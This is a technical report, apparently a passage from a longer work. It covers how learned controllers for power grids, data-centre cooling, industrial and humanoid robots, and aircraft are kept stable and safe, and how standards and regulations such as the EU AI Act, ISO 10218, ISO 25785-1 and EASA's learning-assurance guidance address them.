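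Stewart and colleagues say that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation. They cite a system at the utility Entergy Louisiana as a successful example of closed-loop optimisation. It uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are about to fail, so that crews can replace them in time. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and 48,000 minutes of lost supply, partly by rerouting power automatically. This shows that AI can make a grid more reliable, but it is weak evidence about stability, because replacing a transformer takes hours or days, while a controller that keeps voltage or frequency stable has to act within seconds or less.

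The study also rates how severe the consequences would be if an AI application failed or an attacker manipulated it. Autonomous grid control falls into the highest category. False frequency readings, for example, could make it split the grid unnecessarily, and small, persistent changes in its training could gradually weaken its ability to stabilise the grid. Stewart and colleagues rate the consequences of doing without AI as moderate for autonomous control and high for fault detection. Their ratings are qualitative and depend on the utility, but they support using AI to find faults before giving it control of the grid.

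They advise utilities to keep a manual override, to fall back on operators or simple rules when the AI's confidence is low or its output is out of bounds, and never to leave a critical function to a single AI system. Some utilities also use "watchdog" programs that monitor the AI's input data and processing time. In another arrangement, a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based calculation checks it before it is carried out.

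These measures resemble run-time assurance, but Stewart and colleagues do not specify how early a backup must take over. They illustrate the timing problem with a battery that should respond within one second but whose data take five seconds to arrive. An override cannot fix this, so designers have to shorten the delay or give the AI a slower task.

The study also lists synchronised responses as an operational risk, because many AI systems reacting alike could destabilise frequency or voltage. The meter company Itron plans to add AI processors to a platform with more than 13 million connected devices, and one possible use is voltage optimisation. An error too small to matter in one device could affect the grid if millions of devices made it together. Varying the devices' delays and limiting how fast each one changes its output would reduce this risk, but the team would need to study the devices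 as a group.

### A deployed loop: data-centre cooling

Google uses a learned controller to cool its data centres, a less critical kind of infrastructure. In 2016, its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a program that recommended settings for the cooling systems, and staff decided whether to apply them. In 2018, DeepMind described a successor that applies its settings directly.

Every five minutes, this system collects readings from thousands of sensors and sends them to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use. The system picks the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that satisfy the safety constraints and sends it back to the data centre, where the cooling equipment carries it out.

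DeepMind surrounded the networks with several safeguards:

- The system estimates how confident it is in each action and discards those with low confidence.
- It checks the chosen action against limits set by the data centre's operators.
- The local control system checks the action again, against its own limits, before carrying it out.
- Operators can leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over smoothly.
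- The permitted range of settings is deliberately narrower than the equipment allows, which sacrifices some savings.

The system cut cooling energy by about 12% at first and by around 30% on average after several months, as it gathered more data. DeepMind's account contains no stability proof. Doing without one is reasonable for a slow plant with a tested fallback. The second check runs at the data centre itself, so it matters most if the connection to the cloud fails or the cloud software sends a wrong command.

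Like the cruise control with a limiter, the system could still alternate between two permitted settings, in this case every five minutes. This would waste energy and wear out valves without violating a limit. Operators can easily detect it by counting how often the commands reverse direction, and can return to conventional control when the count is too high.

Another Google project used a simpler learned controller. *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*, published by Lazic and colleagues in 2018, describes a program that controlled the temperature and airflow on a server floor with a linear model learned from a few hours of experiments. At each step, the program used the model to plan a series of commands. A linear model is much easier to analyse than a deep network, and the controller still ran more efficiently than the existing conventional ones.

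Later experiments applied the approach outside Google's own buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites, and lists keeping within the operating constraints as one of the main difficulties. A team copying the design therefore has to set the limits again for each building, with staff who know its equipment.

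### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies across almost all sectors. It bans some uses of AI, imposes transparency duties on others and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Its most detailed duties concern *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that other EU law requires an outside body to assess, such as a lift, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, which includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

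Under the EU AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control training data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and allow for human oversight. For the infrastructure systems in Annex III, they carry out the conformity assessment themselves and don't need an outside body to examine the controller, although a grid operator may still require its own tests before connection.

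An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The amendment made other changes too, so a team should work from the consolidated text.

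Whether a learned controller falls under Annex III depends on how the Act defines "safety component". The definition adopted in 2024 covers a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The second part could include a learned controller for a power plant.

However, the Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water pressure monitoring systems and fire alarm control systems in cloud computing centres. On this reading, a learned fire alarm in a data centre is a safety component, but the cooling controller is not, because the data centre cannot run without cooling.

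Run-time assurance makes the classification harder. If a simple formula monitors the neural network, the maker could argue that neither is a high-risk AI system, because the monitor performs the safety function but may not count as AI, while the network is AI but handles only normal control. That argument is weaker if the monitor misses some dangerous failures, since the network could then still endanger people. The team should record which network failures the monitor contains and ask the responsible authority about doubtful cases.

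Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Makers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Makers may achieve this through measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. They must also protect the systems against attacks such as the manipulation of training data.

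Article 15 does not mention damping, regions of attraction or stability proofs. An unstable controller would be hard to call resilient, so a proof or a set of grid-code tests can support a claim of compliance. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so the maker still has to justify its choice of evidence.

The article does mention "feedback loops", a term that a control engineer can easily misread. Here it refers to biased outputs influencing the later inputs of a system that keeps learning in service. Suppose a utility uses AI to choose which transformers its crews inspect, and retrains the AI on the inspection reports. If the AI wrongly rates an older transformer model as healthy, crews rarely inspect those transformers and find few faults in them. The new training data then seem to confirm the rating.

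Makers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. The rule does not apply to an inverter controller with fixed weights, even if the controller makes the voltage oscillate. By contrast, a maintenance program can reinforce its own bias over several years without sending a command to the grid.

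## Robots: safety functions, balance and the missing stability test

The standards for industrial robots concentrate on whether the robot stops, slows down or limits its force when a person is in danger. Engineers assess the parts that do this separately from the controller that moves the arm. Grid rules limit how long a power plant may oscillate after a disturbance, but the robot standards set no comparable limit for that controller.

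### How an industrial robot gets approved

Approval starts with a *risk assessment*. Following ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, engineers list the ways a machine could hurt someone, estimate how severe and how likely each injury is, and choose measures to reduce the risk. They can remove some hazards by design, for example by rounding a sharp edge. For others they need a safety function, such as a light curtain that stops the arm when somebody reaches in.

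ISO 10218 applies this procedure to industrial robots. Its first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot alone and treats it as partly completed machinery. The second part covers the finished application, including the gripper, workpieces and surroundings. The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because even a slow, light arm can be dangerous if it holds a knife. Engineers can validate an application as collaborative, but not a robot on its own.

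The 2025 edition took nearly eight years to prepare. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), it spells out functional-safety requirements that the previous edition only implied. It also sorts robots into two classes with different requirements, and adds rules on cybersecurity as far as it affects safety. The safety functions it covers include:

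- emergency and protective stops
- monitoring of speed limits
- limits on stopping time and stopping distance
- *speed and separation monitoring*, which slows or stops the robot as a person approaches
- *power and force limiting*, which keeps any contact below the level that hurts

The standard ISO 13849 grades the reliability of such functions in *performance levels* from a to e. According to an IEEE study group's report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), level d is typical for the functions that guard against an industrial robot's most serious risks. At this level, a function may fail dangerously at most about once in a million hours. Engineers can calculate this rate from the known failure rates of switches, sensors and circuits because the functions are simple.

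In the European Union, the arm's maker declares that the arm is ready to be built into a machine, and the company that builds the finished cell declares that the cell complies with the law. An outside certificate is usually optional. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced one for an arm that works without a fence at up to 10 metres per second. The testing company SGS Fimko certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, and its safety functions meet level d. Mantis advertises "Physical AI" but does not state whether a neural network controls the arm's motion. Either way, the certified reliability is that of the safety functions, so it is not evidence that the motion controller is stable.

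### Why a learned arm controller can pass without a proof

Suppose a neural network moves an arm at up to 1 metre per second, and a separate safety controller measures the distance to the nearest person. The safety controller needs 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then travels another 0.15 metres in the 0.3 seconds it takes to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres in the meantime. The safety controller must therefore order the stop while the two are at least

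0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres

apart, plus an allowance for measurement errors. The network's weights appear nowhere in this calculation. It depends on the speed limit, which another safety function enforces, and on the stopping distance, which engineers measure with the heaviest load at full speed. Once the brakes hold the joints, the arm stays where it is. The trusted backup in this arrangement is a brake, and it works from every position the arm can reach.

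An unstable network can still do damage within the limits. If a safety function stops the arm at 250 millimetres per second and the network makes the gripper shake five times a second, the shaking can reach 250/(2π·5), or about 8 millimetres either way, before the function stops the arm. That could ruin a weld and wear out the gears. But the risk assessment already allows movement at this speed near people, so the maker needs no stability proof to protect them.

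ISO 10218-1 has a clause headed "Stability", but it appears under the requirements for the robot's mechanical design, next to packaging and transport, rather than under the control requirements. This placement suggests that the clause concerns a robot tipping over rather than a feedback loop that fails to settle.

This reasoning is valid only if the network cannot change the safety controller's settings or block its stop command. The arm must also hold its load when the power goes off.

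### When stopping makes the robot fall

Cutting the power to a legged robot removes the control that keeps it upright. A robot whose joints lock in mid-stride usually topples too. Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. If such a robot tipped over like a rigid pole from a lean of 1 degree, it would reach 30 degrees in about 1.4 seconds, and its head would hit the floor at about 25 kilometres per hour. A robot with limp joints would crumple and land more slowly, but could still trap a child or a pet.

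Machine builders distinguish between stops that cut the power at once, stops that bring the machine to rest and then cut the power, and stops that bring it to rest but leave the power on. An emergency stop must end with the power off. A standing humanoid falls when it loses power, so it needs time to kneel or lie down first, and during that time its safety depends on the balance controller. If the power stays on, the robot still needs the same controller to keep it from falling.

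Some makers plan how a robot will fall, and others keep people away from it. The German company Neura Robotics builds a humanoid of about 80 kilograms that tries to regain its balance if a knee stops responding and collapses onto itself if it can't, according to its founder in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. Agility's humanoids work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory, so their stability is largely irrelevant to the safety of the people outside.

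Without a cage, the safety distance has to include how far the robot could reach if it fell. Prather and Keller sketch a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, extended in its direction of travel. When a person enters the zone, the robot keeps both feet on the ground and shifts its posture so that any fall would be away from the person. They offer this as an illustration, not as a proposed rule. Adding 1.63 metres for the fall to the 0.89 metres in the earlier example gives a distance of about 2.5 metres, which is more room than many factory aisles have.

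Force limits for collaborative robots do not transfer easily to humanoids. Standards writers derived them for single arms on a fixed or stable base, and Prather and Keller say nobody knows what the limits should be for contact between a humanoid and a person.

### The draft standard for self-balancing robots

BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* makes the case for a new standard by describing the gap in existing ones. ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks, excludes self-balancing machines. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, on service robots, does not apply in factories. A separate ISO draft for industrial mobile robots also excludes self-balancing ones. Prather and Keller found one safety standard that does not exclude them, the American R15.08-1, but its stability tests only check whether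 a heavy or far-reaching load could tip the robot over.

The new standard is ISO 25785-1, described in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms that travel on the ground in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes homes, hospitals and roads, as well as exoskeletons and robots that a person steers continuously. A second part is to cover complete applications.

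The draft defines *actively controlled stability* as the property of a robot that needs active control to remain balanced and could become unstable without power. This definition describes the plant rather than the closed loop and doesn't specify how well the controller must work, so a robot that falls every few minutes can still meet it. It corresponds to the first screening question in the decision about proofs, which is whether the plant is unstable without control.

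In mid-2026, ISO listed the document at stage 30.20, meaning the committee had begun consulting its members on a draft. The draft still needs a wider vote and final approval. ISO approved the project in May 2025 with a 36-month schedule and aims to publish in about May 2028, Carole Franklin of the trade association A3 says in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Until the standard is published, a maker can use the draft to anticipate the requirements but cannot claim conformity.

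Novanta, a component maker in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. If the final text keeps to this, a stability proof will be one of several acceptable kinds of evidence, not a requirement.

Robots for homes and shops come under ISO 13482 instead. Its revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the approval phase by mid-2026. The 2014 edition calls for makers to minimise overturning and falling, and refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs.

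### What "stability" means in these texts

Prather and Keller observe that robot standards have no common definition of stability. Control engineers call a system stable if its state settles at an equilibrium. In everyday speech, a stable machine is one that works without harming anything. People who build humanoids usually call a robot stable if it stands and walks without falling, or at least manages the risk of falling as people do.

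Balance in these texts is closer to forward invariance than to asymptotic stability. Under the permitted pushes, the robot must never enter a state from which it can no longer avoid a fall. A robot that staggers all day without falling has kept its balance, although its state never settles. A robot that has fallen may be lying on the floor in a stable equilibrium, and an asymptotically stable robot with a small region of attraction can still fall after a single push.

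One common measure of how close a robot is to such a state is the *capture point*, the place where it would have to put its foot to come to rest. In a simplified model, all the mass sits at a constant height z above the ground. If the mass is at position x and moves at speed v, the capture point is

ξ = x + v/√(g/z)

For example, a 66-kilogram robot with z = 0.9 metres might stand with its centre of mass above its ankles, 10 centimetres behind its toes. A 200-newton push from behind for a tenth of a second sets it moving at 0.3 metres per second. The capture point is then 9 centimetres ahead of the ankles, still under the foot, so the robot can recover by pressing down with its toes. A 330-newton push of the same length sets it moving at 0.5 metres per second and puts the capture point 15 centimetres ahead, so it has to take a step. If it pivots about its ankles for another 0.2 seconds before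 stepping, it needs a 29-centimetre step.

The formula shows what a robot could do with a good controller but doesn't predict what its network will do. Prather and Keller call such constraints necessary for stability, but not a true measure of it. Most available measures also describe only the present instant, whereas a safety monitor has to predict whether the next planned movement will end in a fall.

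They also question whether performance levels suit balance. A relay fails at some rate per hour, but a balance controller can fail on a wet floor without any fault in its hardware or software. The relevant quantity is how often the robot succeeds at a given task under given conditions, and in 2025 no published standard described how to measure it.

### How makers show balance today

Robot makers rely on evidence from push tests, fall counts and simulations of both. Prather and Keller propose turning these into standard tests for a robot that carries loads in a factory.

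| Proposed test | What happens | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Pushes and pulls on flat, sloping and uneven ground | Largest force withstood, sway, recovery time |
| Walking | Slopes, uneven ground and obstacles | Speed, variation in steps, stumbles and falls, energy use |
| Carrying | Loads of different weights and shapes | Heaviest load, stability margin, fall rate |
| Handling objects | Picking, placing and assembling | Accuracy, time, stability margin |
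| Falling | Testers knock the robot over | Impact forces, final posture, success in recovering |
| Contact with people | Handing over objects or guiding a person | Contact forces, stability margin, the person's comfort |

They want the user and the application to determine the pass mark. They also admit that nobody has proved that a robot that does well in such tests will do well at real work, which involves several tasks at once.

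An international test standard for legged robots has since appeared, according to *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026), a Russian news report. The standard's title matches that of ISO 18646-5, which Prather and Keller described as nearly finished. It covers walking on level ground, stairs, slopes and obstacles, and assesses both whether a robot gets through and how well it moves. This fills part of the gap because buyers can now compare robots, but a performance standard does not determine how many falls are acceptable next to a person.

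If a robot stays upright through 300 random pushes, its makers can claim with 95% confidence that it falls after fewer than 1% of such pushes. At ten pushes a day, that still allows a fall every ten days on average. The choice of pushes matters too, since a robot with one foot in the air is easier to topple than one standing on both. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, used an optimisation program to search for sequences of disturbances that would cause failure, instead of drawing them at random. They found weak disturbances that made even well-regarded learned controllers for four-legged robots fail.

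Most of the evidence on learned walking comes from simulation, because the controllers are trained there. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train a humanoid walking controller in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The program simulates thousands of robots at once, varies their physical properties, places them on rough ground and pushes them. The resulting controllers worked on two commercial humanoids. A team can therefore retrain a walking controller in less time than Yang and colleagues' verifier took on a simple drone.

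Another 2025 study, *SafeFall*, assumes that humanoids will fall. One network monitors the robot and predicts when a fall has become unavoidable. A second network then takes over and protects the head and hands. On a full-size humanoid, this reduced peak contact forces by 68% compared with unprotected falls and prevented 99% of collisions involving fragile parts. This resembles Simplex, except that the monitor and the backup are also learned, so they need the same scrutiny as the trusted parts of a Simplex system. The study measured damage to the robot, but a fall that spares the robot's head may still injure somebody standing beside it.

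No learned walking controller for a complete humanoid appears to have a formal stability certificate. HALO, described earlier, comes closest, but its proof covers only some of the robot's states. Other researchers use Lyapunov functions during training. *CLF-RL* (2025), for example, rewards a humanoid for reducing the value of such a function, which makes an increase less likely but does not rule it out. Humanoids also have too many state variables for the verifiers described earlier.

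Prather and Keller nevertheless think future standards should require both a demonstration that the robot can do a task safely and some guarantee that it will do so under foreseeable disturbances, for instance through constraints built into the controller. They accept that total certainty is impossible, and say learned policies are among the methods that make the remaining risk harder to judge. Standards writers may be slow to respond. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety, while far fewer deal with standards.

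### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the directive that has governed robot sales since 2009. It requires machines to be stable enough not to overturn, fall or move uncontrollably, but prescribes no method for showing that they are. Autonomous machines must also stay within their defined task and movement space.

Makers carry out the conformity assessment for most machines themselves. An outside body must take part if a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function, or if a machine has such a system built in. In the second case, the outside body examines only that system. The maker cannot avoid this examination by following a standard.

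Whether the rule applies depends on what the network does. It doesn't cover an arm with a learned motion controller and conventional stops, but it does cover a network that detects people and orders the stop, because that is a safety function. Nvidia's new safety system for humanoids shows why makers will have to examine this question closely. According to Mint, the system interprets sensor data about hazards and stops the robot.

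A learned balance controller is the difficult case. Prather and Keller regard balance-related actions as part of the safety system, which would bring the network under outside assessment. A maker could argue that balance is ordinary operation and that the safety function is a conventional, controlled collapse, but would then need evidence that the collapse works from every state in which the network might fail. It is also unclear whether the term "self-evolving" covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training. The maker should settle both points with the assessment body before the design is final.

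ISO 25785-1 should appear about 16 months after the Regulation applies, so assessment bodies will have to work without a dedicated standard until then. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists it as a planned European standard too. Following it would create a legal presumption of conformity only once the Commission had cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

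The Machinery Regulation overlaps with the AI Act. The Act's 2024 text would have required the maker of an AI safety component that needed outside assessment to satisfy both laws. In May 2026, Parliament and Council reached a compromise on the Digital Omnibus that would remove machinery from the Act's direct scope and have the Commission add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. Any such additions will determine what an assessment body can ask about a learned safety function.

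### Road vehicles

Cars have had a numerical stability test for years. For electronic stability control, American regulators prescribe a sharp swerve in one direction and then the other. One second after the steering ends, the car's rate of turn must be at most 35% of its peak, and after 1.75 seconds at most 20%. Automated driving has no equivalent test. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers dangerous behaviour without a fault, which is the approach Prather and Keller recommend for humanoids. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in vehicles, including its training data and its monitoring in use. UL 4600 calls for the developer of an autonomous vehicle to make a *safety case*, an argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A proof about the steering loop could support that argument, but none of these standards requires such a proof.

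## Aircraft: written stability margins and rules for learned systems

Aviation authorities have regulated stability for much longer than the bodies that oversee robots have. Airliner manufacturers must show that an aircraft's oscillations die out, and designers of military flight controls also work to numerical gain and phase margins. These requirements predate learned controllers. The newer rules for machine learning mainly cover how developers train and test a network, and they do not yet apply to networks that fly airliners.

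### What the airworthiness rules require

A disturbed aeroplane can oscillate in three main ways, which Flying's *Dynamic Stability* describes for pilots. The *short period* is a rapid pitching of the nose, the *phugoid* is a slow exchange of height and speed, and *Dutch roll* combines rolling with yawing (swinging the nose from side to side).

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 25.171* (2023) requires large aeroplanes to be stable about all three axes. A separate section, *Dynamic stability*, requires short-period oscillations to be "heavily damped", whether the pilot holds the controls still or lets go. Dutch roll must be positively damped with the controls free and controllable without exceptional pilot skill. The section sets no limit for the phugoid, which is slow enough for a pilot to correct.

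The rule does not define "heavily damped". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, explains in its flight-test guidance that the swing should shrink to a tenth of its original size within about two cycles, which corresponds to a damping ratio of 0.18. For small aeroplanes, an older version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Dynamic stability* also required Dutch roll to shrink to a tenth within seven cycles below 18,000 feet and within 13 cycles above, or damping ratios of about 0.05 and 0.03. The Code's present rule, *Stability*, requires only short-period and Dutch roll stability in normal operations, and makers rely on industry standards for the details.

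Like grid codes, these rules describe how the aeroplane moves and not how its controller works. A neural network could therefore damp the Dutch roll, as conventional *yaw dampers* do on many airliners. But if a large aeroplane needs an automatic system to pass, the maker must also meet the Code of Federal Regulations' *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems*, which dates from 1970:

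- The pilot must receive a clear warning of any failure that would be unsafe if it went unnoticed.
- The pilot must be able to counter the failure at first, without exceptional skill or strength, by switching the system off or moving the controls in the normal way.
- After any single failure, at the worst speed and altitude for that failure, the aeroplane must remain safely controllable and stable enough to continue the flight and land.

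These conditions suit a system whose components break, but a network can also give a dangerous command while every component works as designed. If three computers run the same network and compare their outputs, the comparison will reveal a broken computer, but a mistake in the weights produces the same command in all three and triggers no warning. To catch such a mistake, the maker would need a monitor that checks the aeroplane's motion independently of the network.

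A monitor can also fail silently, and nobody may discover it until the network makes a mistake. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened the rules for large aeroplanes to deal with faults that stay hidden for more than one flight. Makers must now limit the chance that two failures together cause a catastrophe if either could be hidden in this way. If their safety assessment relies on maintenance checks, they must also add those checks to the aeroplane's mandatory instructions.

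### The military margins

The civil rules above contain no figures for gain and phase margins, which allow for errors in the model. The usual 6 decibels and 45 degrees come from MIL-F-9490D, an American military specification of 1975, and its successor, SAE's AS94900, retains them. The 1975 specification varies the margins with the frequency of the oscillation and the speed of the aircraft:

| Frequency of the oscillation | Normal operating speeds | Limit speed |
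|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 Hz | 4.5 dB and 30° | 3 dB and 20° |
| From 0.06 Hz to the first bending mode of the structure | 6 dB and 45° | 4.5 dB and 30° |
| Above the first bending mode | 8 dB and 60° | 6 dB and 45° |

The gain margin applies in both directions, so a loop that needs a 6-decibel margin must stay stable whether its gain doubles or halves. The required margins are larger at high frequencies because engineers can predict the bending of wings and fuselage less accurately than the motion of a rigid aircraft. At 15% above the limit speed, the loop only has to be stable with its nominal gain and phase.

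If a controller has several feedback paths, engineers vary one at a time and keep the others at their nominal values. This can miss a fragile loop like the one Seiler and colleagues constructed, in which small simultaneous changes cause instability.

### How makers show compliance

Engineers build a model of the aeroplane's aerodynamics from calculations and wind-tunnel measurements. They choose a speed, altitude, weight and centre of gravity, find the control settings for steady flight, and approximate the equations of motion near that condition with linear ones. They then add the controller, its delays and the motors that move the control surfaces, and calculate the damping and stability margins. They repeat this analysis for other combinations. With 20 speeds, 15 altitudes, five weights and five centres of gravity, there are 7,500 cases.

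The linear calculation leaves out effects such as the limit on how fast a control surface can move. That limit caused the simulated X-29 to diverge. Engineers therefore also simulate the full equations and run the flight software on a test rig with real control hardware.

Flight tests start at moderate speeds and expand in steps towards the edges of the flight envelope. To excite the short period, a fast pitching oscillation, the pilot briefly pushes and pulls the control, then holds it still or releases it while instruments record the overshoots. Aviation Safety's *Dynamic Stability* says certification requires this oscillation to be heavily damped at every permitted centre of gravity. To measure the stability margins, engineers add small oscillating signals to the control commands at many frequencies and compare the aircraft's response with the model's prediction. If the two differ, they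 correct the model before letting the aircraft fly faster.

This method relies on interpolation. Nobody flies all 7,500 cases, but the controller's gains change gradually from one case to the next, according to a table that engineers can inspect.

### Why a network can pass and still be unstable

The balancing device from the earlier sections shows how little the margins can establish about a nonlinear loop. Near the upright position, a lean of x becomes 1.2x − 0.9x at the next step. Multiplying the gain by a factor m changes this to (1.2 − 0.9m)·x, so the lean shrinks as long as m is between 0.22 and 2.44. The gain can therefore rise by 7.8 decibels or fall by 13. The phase margin is 55 degrees, equivalent to a delay of 23 milliseconds. The device meets the military requirement of 6 decibels and 45 degrees, yet it falls over from a lean of 5.1 degrees because its motor is too weak.

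The phase margin also does not show how delay shrinks the region of attraction. A delay of 20 milliseconds is within the margin, but with that delay the device falls over if pushed to a lean of 4.2 degrees. A margin for a network is more informative if it includes a starting region. For example, the team could require that the device recover from every lean of up to 4 degrees with an extra delay of 20 milliseconds.

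*Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* raises the same problem for missiles. A nonlinear system can be unstable at a flight condition where its linear approximation passes every check. This becomes more likely as the aerodynamics become more nonlinear, such as at hypersonic speeds. The real aerodynamics may also differ so much from the simulated ones that even a comfortable stability margin in simulation is weak evidence that the missile will be stable in flight.

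Conventional flight controllers also face nonlinear aerodynamics, but a network adds its own nonlinearity because its response to a small change can differ from one state to the next. The 7,500 cases would therefore have to include large pitch rates, sideslips and control movements as well as steady flight. Even a good margin in every case would not prove the loop stable, because the network's gain can change from step to step. An earlier example showed that switching between two stable controllers can make a plant diverge, and a network that changes its gain quickly can do the same.

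The missile paper describes a compromise in which a learned policy adjusts the gains of a conventional controller. Engineers can limit the adjustments so that every permitted set of gains leaves an adequate margin in the linear model, and then follow a certification procedure similar to today's. In the paper's simulations, this controller performed worse than a fully learned one. A team that uses this design should also limit how fast the gains can change.

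### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has done the most detailed regulatory work on machine learning in aviation. Conventional software assurance traces each part of the code back to a requirement. A network's individual weights can't be traced this way, so EASA instead asks for evidence about the data and the training, an approach it calls *learning assurance*.

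EASA developed the approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that writes autonomous flight software. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing going up the other. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a W, which inserts the training of a network into the middle:

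1. The team writes requirements for the network and collects data that represent the intended conditions.
2. It decides how to train the network and how to choose between candidates.
3. It trains the candidates, selects one and evaluates it on separate test data.
4. It converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer and checks that the accuracy, timing and memory use are still acceptable.
5. It verifies independently that it used the data correctly and that they cover the requirements, and then tests the complete system.

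Separate test data can reasonably be used to estimate how well a network recognises other aircraft in camera images, because the network's last answer hardly affects the next image. A controller, however, influences its own future inputs, so a small average error in step 3 is not evidence of stability. Step 5 therefore has to include closed-loop tests and is also the natural place for a stability proof.

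Control engineers may misread "stability" in EASA's guidance, which uses the word for two other properties: small changes to the training data should barely change the trained network, and small changes to a network's input should barely change its output. The cruise control with a gain of 2.5 has the second property, since its command changes by only 2.5 times the change in its input, but the car's speed still swings ever further from its target.

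A verifier can prove that a network's outputs change little. EASA studied such formal methods with the avionics company Collins Aerospace in 2023, using a network that estimates how long a bearing will last, not one that controls an aircraft. EASA (2026) suggests questions for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities to put to applicants about the choice of data, performance, generalisation, robustness and other topics. The questions do not cover whether a closed loop returns to its equilibrium.

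### What the proposals cover

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It adapts the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aviation only through aviation's own rules. According to Unmanned Airspace, a news site, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. It applies to Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with them. According to the website 120magl, specification DS.AI.010 excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in operation.

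These limits would exclude most ways of giving a network control of an airliner. A network that imitates an existing flight controller uses supervised learning, which the proposal covers, but its failure could cause a crash. A network trained by reinforcement learning would be excluded even if its failure were harmless. The proposal also excludes online learning, which would rule out a network that adapts in flight. The more likely candidates are functions that a pilot or a conventional system can safely take over.

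Human oversight at Level 2 is also a poor fit for a stabilising controller, because a pilot cannot judge 80 commands a second and reject the bad ones, as they could with a suggested route.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper, a separate, non-binding guidance document, and accepted comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, systems that reason from explicit rules and knowledge, and Level 3, or "advanced automation", in which people supervise from a distance or are absent. The previous issue, from 2024, covered only machine learning at Levels 1 and 2.

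*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post by mefby, summarises the opening chapters of EASA's document. In them, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, so developers should define the conditions in which it may operate and manage the remaining uncertainty. If no person supervises a Level 3 system, an independent "operational oversight system", similar to the monitor in run-time assurance, could do so. Developers could also run a system in "shadow" operation to collect experience. For a learned controller, such a trial cannot reveal instability, because another controller is flying the aircraft and the network's errors never affect its own inputs.

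EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build the general specifications into the rules for airworthiness, operations and air traffic management. Its September 2026 list of recent work includes the first proposal and Issue 03 but not the second proposal.

Until such rules apply, authorities can approve a novel design through *special conditions*, requirements written for a particular design or technology. EASA reported in 2023 that certification projects were already using its concept papers in this way. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* applies the same approach to small aeroplanes, on the grounds that the existing specifications are inadequate for machine learning.

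The AI systems closest to approval provide information. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first certified system to warn pilots of a possible runway overrun and the next to detect other aircraft. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists EASA's use cases as of November 2025, none of which is a flight control loop.

### The FAA and the joint industry standard

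In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA said it intends to work within existing safety requirements, start with lower-risk uses of AI and rely on industry standards where it can. The roadmap separates *learned* AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, from *learning* AI, which continues to change. An authority can examine a learned network as one version of a design, as with other software, but a learning network may change after approval, so the FAA expects it to need different methods.

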